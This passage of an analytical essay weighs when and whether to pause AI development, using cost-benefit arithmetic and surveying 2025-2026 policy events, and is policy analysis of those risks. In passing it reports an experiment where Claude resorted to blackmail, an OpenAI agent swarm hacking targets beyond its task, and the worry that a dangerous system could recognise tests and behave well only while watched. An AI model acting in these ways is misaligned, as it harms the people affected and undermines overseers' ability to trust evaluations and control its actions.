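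Tom Davidson, who builds models of AI progress, similarly describes pauses as "limited chips" to use at the best moment. He tentatively suggests that, for some problems, a pause could be ten times as useful once AI is capable enough to help solve them. If that were right, waiting would be better whenever the chance of still being able to pause in time was above 10 percent. If the later pause were only twice as useful, the chance would have to be above 50 percent.

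An invented example shows how much the date can matter. A government can pause AI once, for one year, starting on 1 January. Without a pause, the point of no return has a 10 percent chance of coming in 2027, 20 percent in 2028, 30 percent in 2029, 20 percent in 2030 and 20 percent in 2031. A pause that starts in the same year as the point of no return removes half the risk, one that starts a year earlier removes 30 percent, and one that starts two years earlier removes 10 percent. A pause that starts more than two years earlier, or after the point of no return, removes nothing.

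The last column is for a different kind of pause, which can last as long as necessary and halves the risk if it starts in time.

| Start of the pause | Chance of being too late | Risk removed, one-year pause | Risk removed, open-ended pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 0% | 14% | 50% |
| January 2028 | 10% | 21% | 45% |
| January 2029 | 30% | 23% | 35% |
| January 2030 | 60% | 16% | 20% |
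| January 2031 | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The best start for the one-year pause is January 2029, although there is a 30 percent chance that this is too late. Under Colbourn's rule, the government would start a year earlier. That is only two percentage points worse than starting on the best date, whereas starting a year late is seven points worse, so a government unsure of its forecast should lean towards the earlier start.

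If the government knew the year of the point of no return, its one-year pause would remove 50 percent of the risk instead of 23 percent. For a pause that costs 1 percent of the loss, this would lower the break-even probability from about 4 percent to 2 percent.

The open-ended pause removes the most risk if it starts at once, and knowing the year wouldn't increase the amount of risk it removes. But the date affects what the pause costs. If each year of pausing costs 1 percent of the loss, a government that starts in 2027 and has to keep the pause in place for five years needs a probability of at least 10 percent to break even.

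Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, argues in *AI pause*, a post on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, that a successful pause would make the next one easier, because governments would have built the machinery for it and the public would have seen that stopping is possible. She also thinks nobody can stop AI development the moment they decide to. If a pause takes a year to arrange, a government that wants it to start in January 2029 has to decide by January 2028.

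In the example, an immediate pause reduces risk by nine points less than a pause in 2029. Grace could still be right overall if pausing now also improved later pauses by more than nine points. Davidson accepts that a pause today might make another more likely, but fears it would make another less likely if people see nothing useful come of it. A commenter on Grace's post thinks governments could get most of the benefit by building the machinery for a pause without pausing yet.

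Governments and companies may also need a date so that they all stop together. One commenter on *Pausing AI ASAP is preferable to agreeing to pause at some*, a post in favour of stopping soon, replied that nobody can stop every training run the moment an agreement is signed. One company could instead offer to stop by the end of a given month if its rival does the same. They would choose that month to coordinate, as Sweden chose a day in 1967 to switch to driving on the right, and nobody would have to believe that missing it would lead to disaster. Another commenter worried that companies would borrow and build as fast as they could before the agreed date, which is a reason to keep the notice short.

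### What would a delay cost?

If superintelligence could cure diseases and slow ageing, a pause would cost lives. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

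where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality is true for any x below about 97 percent.

This figure applies to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, so it has little bearing on a pause. When Bostrom lets people choose the timing, the best course in many of his models is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. Researchers could make rapid progress during that pause because they would have the actual system to study. Bostrom and Colbourn therefore disagree more about when to pause than about whether to pause.

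Bostrom's daily figure also gives a rough idea of C. It adds up to 62 million deaths a year, or about 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have prevented all of them from its first day, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year pause would lead to about 0.75 percent as many deaths as extinction would. If the pause removed half the risk of extinction, it would break even when that risk was 1.5 percent. Bostrom's models assume a higher death rate of one in 40 a year, which would raise the break-even probability to about 5 percent. For a pause of a year or two, the actual death rate seems the better choice.

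Both versions count only people alive now, the perspective Bostrom chose for the paper. Counting future generations would make extinction a much greater loss. Critics add that his simplest model would also justify killing 96 percent of people for certain to give the rest 1,400 years of life, which hardly anyone would accept. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and he reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing. But Bostrom is right that a delay has victims too, and that the old and the seriously ill would lose most from it.

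### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose doubts about extinction estimates came up earlier, would object to the formula's first term, p. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they look for a sound way to estimate p and don't find one.

Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to human extinction caused by AI has ever happened. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how technology and governments will develop. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore rely on personal judgement, and in the 2022 tournament the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent.

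Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's record on other questions can't establish whether her estimates for very unlikely events are accurate. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling them apart by their Brier scores. So even a long and excellent record can't show whether someone's 1 percent should have been one in a million. By the same rough calculation, it would take about a million forecasts to detect a forecaster who never went below 10 percent, which is still far more than anyone makes.

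Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that would help at a wide range of possible risk levels, even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

Aryeh Englander, who studies how to model AI risk, replied in a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, by asking how they could be confident that restrictions would make the risk worse if nobody can estimate it. Their essay's partial answer is that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof, whether or not their opponents can prove anything. That may be a good principle for governments, but it doesn't support the further claim that restrictions increase the risk, which needs its own evidence.

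Another commenter raised a problem with s. An astronomer can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody will try to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of developing them. So it isn't clear what p is the probability of, or what a pause would reduce.

These objections seriously weaken the case for an expensive pause, since anyone proposing one must show that the risk is well above a high threshold. They weaken the case for cheap preparation less. For instance, a way of checking whether data centres have stopped training might cost only 0.01 percent of the loss. If it removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.1 percent, and nobody has the evidence to be confident that the risk is lower than that.

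### From "we don't know" to "it will be fine"

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander describes an argument that because nobody has any idea how AI will turn out, it will be fine. His example is the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, that extinction is a distant possibility like every other future, and that people should "take the plunge."

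Alexander asks readers to imagine an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want wouldn't show that the chance of an attack was only 1 percent, because the possibilities needn't be equally likely.

Past cases don't settle whether AI will kill humanity. A hundred major inventions haven't, which suggests that AI won't either. But Alexander can also argue that each more intelligent species in the human family tree replaced the one before it.

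Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, which is to give a statement a 50 percent probability, has the same weakness as the list of aliens' motives. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will kill half of everyone" and "AI will kill nobody" can't all have a 50 percent chance. He doesn't really need the rule, since he says he has thought about the question at length, and his estimate in that post was 33 percent.

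Cowen also has a better argument than the one Alexander attacks. Destruction is easier to imagine than the many small adjustments that keep a society working, so people who think about AI for a long time may become too pessimistic. This is a good reason for them to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, but not to conclude that it is small enough to ignore.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists 14 errors in thinking about when AGI will arrive, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. A campaigner who says "nobody can rule out 2027, so we must assume it" is making a similar mistake, because uncertainty doesn't prove that disaster is near either.

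### Could tiny odds justify anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists is reason enough to believe, because the reward is infinite. If the possible loss is large enough, the same reasoning can justify almost any pause at almost any probability of that loss.

Suppose a pause would do as much harm as the deaths of 83 million people, 1 percent of everyone alive, and would halve the risk of human extinction from AI. Counting only people alive today, the pause would do more good than harm if the risk without it were above 2 percent. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, and those count equally, that threshold falls to about one in 6,000. A large enough future population could lower it to one in a billion.

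The usual reply is that most people who want a pause aren't relying on tiny odds. Homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than 1 percent a year, and nobody calls that Pascal's wager. This is a fair reply from someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, but it doesn't help someone who started with a tiny probability and justified a pause by counting the future generations at stake.

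Another problem with her argument is that a pause could also cause extinction, perhaps by giving a reckless country time to take the lead. She has to multiply that probability by the same enormous loss, so the size of the loss no longer helps her choose. She is left comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes the more modest argument that people should allow at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within five years and can't be confident that humanity would long survive it. If half of such cases ended in catastrophe, the risk would be 0.5 percent over that period. That would not justify a pause that breaks even at a 2 percent risk, but it could easily justify research and preparation.

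A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* thinks even 1 percent is far too high, because the prior chance of superintelligence in any one decade is much lower and there is little evidence that it is near. The second claim is much harder to defend given METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### A 10 percent date that keeps moving

In 2022 Colbourn thought there was roughly a 10 percent chance of AGI within ten years. By January 2026 he thought there was the same chance of AGI within the year. The date he attached to that 10 percent chance had moved about six years earlier in less than four years, which critics could take as a sign that he was never measuring anything.

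A date should move when the evidence changes, as the Metaculus median did, but under this rule it also moves when nothing changes. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent every year, the date by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving is always a year away, so a forecaster who follows the rule will name a later date each year. She has a 59 percent chance of getting through five years without AGI, and a 35 percent chance of getting through ten. Many listeners would stop believing her long before then, even if her probability had been right all along.

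She could avoid this by giving the annual risk instead of a new deadline each January. "There is a 10 percent chance every year until we act" is less dramatic than naming a year, but it doesn't go out of date. She should also choose her forecasts in advance, because anyone free to switch sources can nearly always find one whose 10 percent date is close. In 2022 a critic asked Colbourn for survey evidence, and another commenter supplied a figure of about 8 percent by 2032 from a 2019 survey. That was close to Colbourn's own number, and it was harder to accuse him of picking it to suit his argument.

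### Plans that work for several dates

A good plan, according to thezvi, works whether or not 2027 turns out to be decisive. He thinks it's unlikely, but a realistic possibility, that humanity will pass the point of no return that year. He says he hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

Because the date is uncertain, governments could do better with a standing ability to pause AI that they can use more than once, provided that a basic version is ready soon. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate would come too late if 2027 is decisive, and a single six-month pause in early 2027, with nothing to follow it, would fail if the danger comes in 2030. Even a crude way to halt the largest training runs would be worth having in 2027, and governments could improve it later.

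Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates, because experts still disagree after years of debate. His own median for AI able to take over the world, or at least to double the pace of science, is 2038. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026, Ord couldn't rule out such AI arriving within nine months. Someone with that forecast has reason both to prepare for an emergency and to start work that will take ten years.

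This also helps with the choice that worried Elmore. Under the invented probabilities in the pause example, a safety project that finishes in January 2029 has a 70 percent chance of being in time. It is a better choice than a project that finishes in January 2027 if it would do at least 1.43 times as much good.

For some decisions, a condition may be able to replace the date. *We're not ready* describes a pause that would end once developers knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, with a new pause beginning before they went beyond that point. The pauses could add up to decades. Bostrom similarly argues that once people can test an AI system, they should decide in advance how to respond to the results instead of fixing a launch date.

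He imagines a system whose chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. The average is 50 percent. He assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20 percent risk fails a fifth of the time. A single pass would lower the average to about 20 percent, and a single failure would raise it to about 80 percent.

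A 20 percent risk of catastrophe is still terrible, so passing one test would hardly be enough. The method also assumes that a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well until the test ends. If it could, passing would be much weaker evidence of safety, and governments would need a way to stop development without relying on test results.

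## How have dated warnings shaped the policy debate?

Dated warnings have reached a vice president, members of Congress and the heads of the leading AI companies, but it is hard to find anyone who changed a policy because of a date. A policy change that follows a warning is weak evidence that the warning caused it. Better evidence would be a decision-maker explaining what changed her mind, or taking a clearly different position after hearing the warning.

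### Who read *AI 2027*?

Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 New York Times interview that he had read the scenario, and Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* also reports that he read it. Asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

There is little sign that *AI 2027* changed his position. Two months before it came out, he told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety was no way to win the future of AI. In September 2026, when company heads asked for regulation, he agreed that AI has risks but said the request felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

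Some members of Congress began to talk about losing control of AI soon after *AI 2027* appeared. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing in June 2025 where they showed a grasp of the subject that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". One asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with. But the members mentioned other reasons for concern, including a witness's testimony and an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had resorted to blackmail. *AI 2027* may have contributed to their concern, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

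Two White House advisers used the near-term dates to dismiss the warnings. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that the doomers had been wrong. He argued that they had expected one company's model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models were performing about equally well. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, said that year that the idea of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and that events had effectively disproved it.

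None of the forecast's dates had arrived, so events had not disproved it. A critic can reasonably doubt a forecast before its date, and the similar scores were some evidence against a runaway leader. But the early year made the forecast easy to attack, and opponents declared the matter settled after a single disappointing product.

### Four days in September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation looks more influential. He left Anthropic on 8 September, and four days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow down. A Reuters explainer, Geo News' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), reports that old warnings became more urgent that month because researchers had attached "both a timeline and a probability" to them. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Coxon brought the fear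 into the mainstream and so made people more receptive to Amodei.

Amodei gives two other reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets unrelated to their task. The phrase in his title comes from a letter, which he links to, that more than a thousand AI employees had signed in July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at the company "in recent weeks". So both companies had probably been thinking about pacing before Coxon resigned. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published and how many people listened, but the hacks had also been in the news for weeks.

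Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", although Reuters called the executives' request a pause. He wants the companies to accept outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, then to agree on limits within democratic countries, and finally to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He aims to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

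That aim doesn't depend on a known date. He wants critical capability to arrive in 2028 or 2029 if it would otherwise arrive in 2027, and in 2032 or 2033 if it would otherwise arrive in 2031. But the extra time has to be useful. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners requested in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. He thinks studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is close to Scott Alexander's argument for saving a short pause until there are dangerous models to learn from.

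In the essay, Amodei also worries that within six to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He is describing what a swarm could do, and the damage he mentions is hundreds of billions of dollars, not extinction. If September 2027 passes without a takeover, nobody will know whether swarms lacked the ability or none tried.

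Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis supported Amodei, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Jensen Huang of chipmaker Nvidia thought the risks were overblown. Sacks suspected an attempt to burden newer rivals with rules, and told companies frightened by their own models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In China, the state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, objected that slowing down was not enough. He told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, that the world needs "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium".

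President Trump rejected calls for more AI regulation on 14 September. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*, he wrote that China would benefit from restrictions, that AI and data centres could do more for the economy than oil or gold, and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Because he rejected the danger altogether, a better forecast of its date would not have addressed his objection.

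### From the accord to December

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as Washington's response to a run of safety failures and sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of all this. Amodei called the accord "a start". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it is not a law and provides no common auditor or single testing method.

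Trump also ordered the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. The government's term therefore covers AI that already exists, so a warning that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 makes little sense in that terminology.

In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to the findings and promised new safety measures. This suggests a connection, but he also said Anthropic had arranged the investigation earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

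Later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and the pace of the frontier. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) treats the concern about authoritarian states as an objection to a pause that China doesn't join.

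 He asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

Congress has yet to pass anything. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) doesn't mention METR's report, which came out a month earlier. The article attributes that week's urgency to hearings on whether powerful Nvidia chips could have reached China. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for treating AI development as a national emergency and proposes to ban superintelligence permanently. His bill with Representative Greg Casar would also pause advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants some guardrails but has described slowing AI down as an "impossible endeavor".

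Democrats will control Congress from January and intend to regulate AI, though they have not agreed on a bill. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun spending at least a million dollars on a campaign to halt all frontier development. Its director argues that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Coxon's post, Amodei's essay and a lot of news about hacking appeared that same month, so it's unclear from the poll which of them, if any, people were responding to.

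### Do short dates feed a race?

People who expect AGI equally soon can favor opposite policies. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, in which he argued that AGI could arrive by 2027. He expected the first country to reach superintelligence to gain a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. On this view, an early date for AGI is a reason for the United States to hurry.

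In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique published by Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) warns that leaders who believe AGI is near could justify almost anything to win the race to build it. They might nationalise AI companies or exclude foreign researchers, and so damage the cooperation that could make AI safer. He compares this thinking to the anti-communist scares of the Cold War and to the domino theory, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam. If AGI were ten years further away, governments would have time to build trust and researchers to work on alignment.

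Much of Kannegieter's case against 2027 is now outdated. He wrote that language models can't reason, and cited a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43 percent and people averaged 84. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent. But his warning about panic would apply even if Aschenbrenner turned out to be right about 2027.

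In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. This is the kind of policy Kannegieter feared. The commission may have got the idea from Aschenbrenner, but the timing doesn't show that it did, and rivalry with China was already its subject.

A short date doesn't by itself make racing sensible. Suppose a government believes that its rival will race whatever it does. If it races too, it has an even chance of winning, but the risk that somebody loses control of AI rises from 20 to 30 percent. Call the difference between winning and losing one unit, and let a catastrophe be K units worse than losing. Racing is better only if

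0.7 × 0.5 > 0.1 × K

The left side is the benefit of possibly winning, and the right side is the harm from the extra risk. Racing is better if K is below 3.5. A government that thinks a catastrophe would be seven units worse than losing, twice that threshold, should slow down even though its rival won't. The calculation doesn't include a date. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both took 2027 seriously, and they disagree about what to do mainly because they weigh the dangers of losing and of catastrophe differently and aren't equally hopeful about an agreement with China.

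The date can still matter indirectly. With two years left, a government may decide that there is no time to negotiate and verify a treaty, and take it as given that its rival will race. It may also think that a lead of a few months would be decisive, though such a lead would hardly matter over 20 years.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus claims that warnings of imminent AGI have already backfired. He says the people who made them wanted to slow AI down but gave the companies free publicity, made them rich, and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation. His example is the dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

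The evidence supports Marcus's theory only as a possibility. He doesn't cite an official who says a doomer's date persuaded him, and the companies were already advertising their products energetically without help. Sacks and Krishnan don't fit the theory well, because they rejected imminent AGI and still opposed slowing down. Trump also says that whoever wins AI wins, while calling the danger a hoax. It is more plausible that politicians accepted the message about AI's power but not its danger.

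People who give short dates can reply that their warnings also won support for slowing down, including from more than a thousand employees and several company heads. The AI Futures Project itself now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States and China. But this reply has the same weakness as Marcus's claim. Amodei says that faster progress and a hack convinced him, so warnings may have had little to do with his support.

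Marcus could have made a stronger case from Anthropic's history. Amodei writes that the company was founded out of concern about the risks and was meant to set an example of building AI carefully. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". So fear of AI helped create one of the leading competitors in the AI race. But that fear was about how dangerous AI would be, and it would probably have had the same effect if no one had named a year.

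### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Marcus also argues that "unrealistic melodrama sucks away attention" from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography made without consent. He offers no data, but the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI catastrophe, about AI's present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

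The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. A reader can easily worry about both extinction and fake pornography, but a Senate committee has limited time, and a day spent on one leaves less for the other. To test whether warnings about extinction crowd out other subjects in politics, researchers would have to compare how much time and money legislators gave to each subject before and after a prominent warning.

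Concern about extinction does not seem to have displaced other concerns in the American proposals of 2026. According to AP, the White House's March framework asks Congress to protect children, intellectual property and free speech, to limit increases in electricity bills, and to teach people to use AI. Amodei wants states to remain free to regulate AI in most areas, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* specifically leaves child safety and consumer protection to them. Some measures would help with both extinction risk and more ordinary harms. For example, a duty to report incidents would reveal ordinary cyberattacks as well as agents escaping control.

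### Dates and thresholds

A government or company can also tie its policy to what AI can do. Developers' safety thresholds work this way. A company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises to put certain safeguards in place before it continues with any model that has the ability.

Such a rule needs no forecast. A pause planned for the end of 2028 comes too late if the dangerous ability arrives in 2027, and seven years early if it arrives in 2035. A threshold applies in either year. Several of the proposals from 2026 also use an event or a condition where one might expect a date:

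| Proposal | When it starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger's moratorium | immediately | no fixed end |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | when the bill becomes law | when a regulator has set safety rules |
| AI Futures Project's slowdown | when the major powers agree | superintelligence in about 2040 |
| Anthropic's waiting period | when a model that advances the frontier finishes training | 14 days later |
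| A typical safety threshold | when a model shows a named ability | when the safeguards are ready |

Anthropic adopted the waiting period in November as an experiment. For 14 days, it will not use the new model for research to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the offer nearly left him speechless. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks the proposal is closer to 85. He wants to stop because nobody in the car can see where the edge is.

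The arithmetic supports him about the size of the offer. If six more generations of models separate the present from a critical level of capability, six 14-day waiting periods add up to 84 days. Gaining even one of Amodei's extra years would take 26 generations. Each real delay would be shorter than 14 days, because the previous model can continue the research. Amodei himself calls the offer only "a first small step".

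A threshold is useful only if it can be measured reliably. Zvi reports that in November Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for faster research, but METR's estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could easily have been on either side of the threshold. A company can always find a reason to wait for better data then, unless the rule specifies in advance who decides and what happens when the result is unclear.

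The measurement can also come too late. The public waited 113 days, until 5 November, to learn that Anthropic's July models might already have passed the company's early warning threshold. That wait was longer than METR's shortest doubling time.

A company can also measure the wrong thing. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in late November OpenAI proposed to pace AI by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as the model improves. OpenAI published its own record and asked other companies to do the same. The measure is precise, but it covers pretraining, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while making its models much more capable through reinforcement learning afterwards.

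Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, included a commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready for the models it was training. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy and dropped the commitment. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to someone less careful. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. Seven months later, Amodei told the whole industry to slow down.

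If thresholds were written into law, companies couldn't change them at will, but they could still comply in name only. thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. He also says the embedded evaluators have received less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

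A date could make evasion harder. For example, a law could require that from January 2028 no company train a more capable model unless an independent evaluator has shown that its existing models are below the threshold. A company with poor measurements would then have to improve them or stop. Legislators could choose that date because evaluators need about a year to prepare, without believing it is the last chance to prevent a catastrophe.
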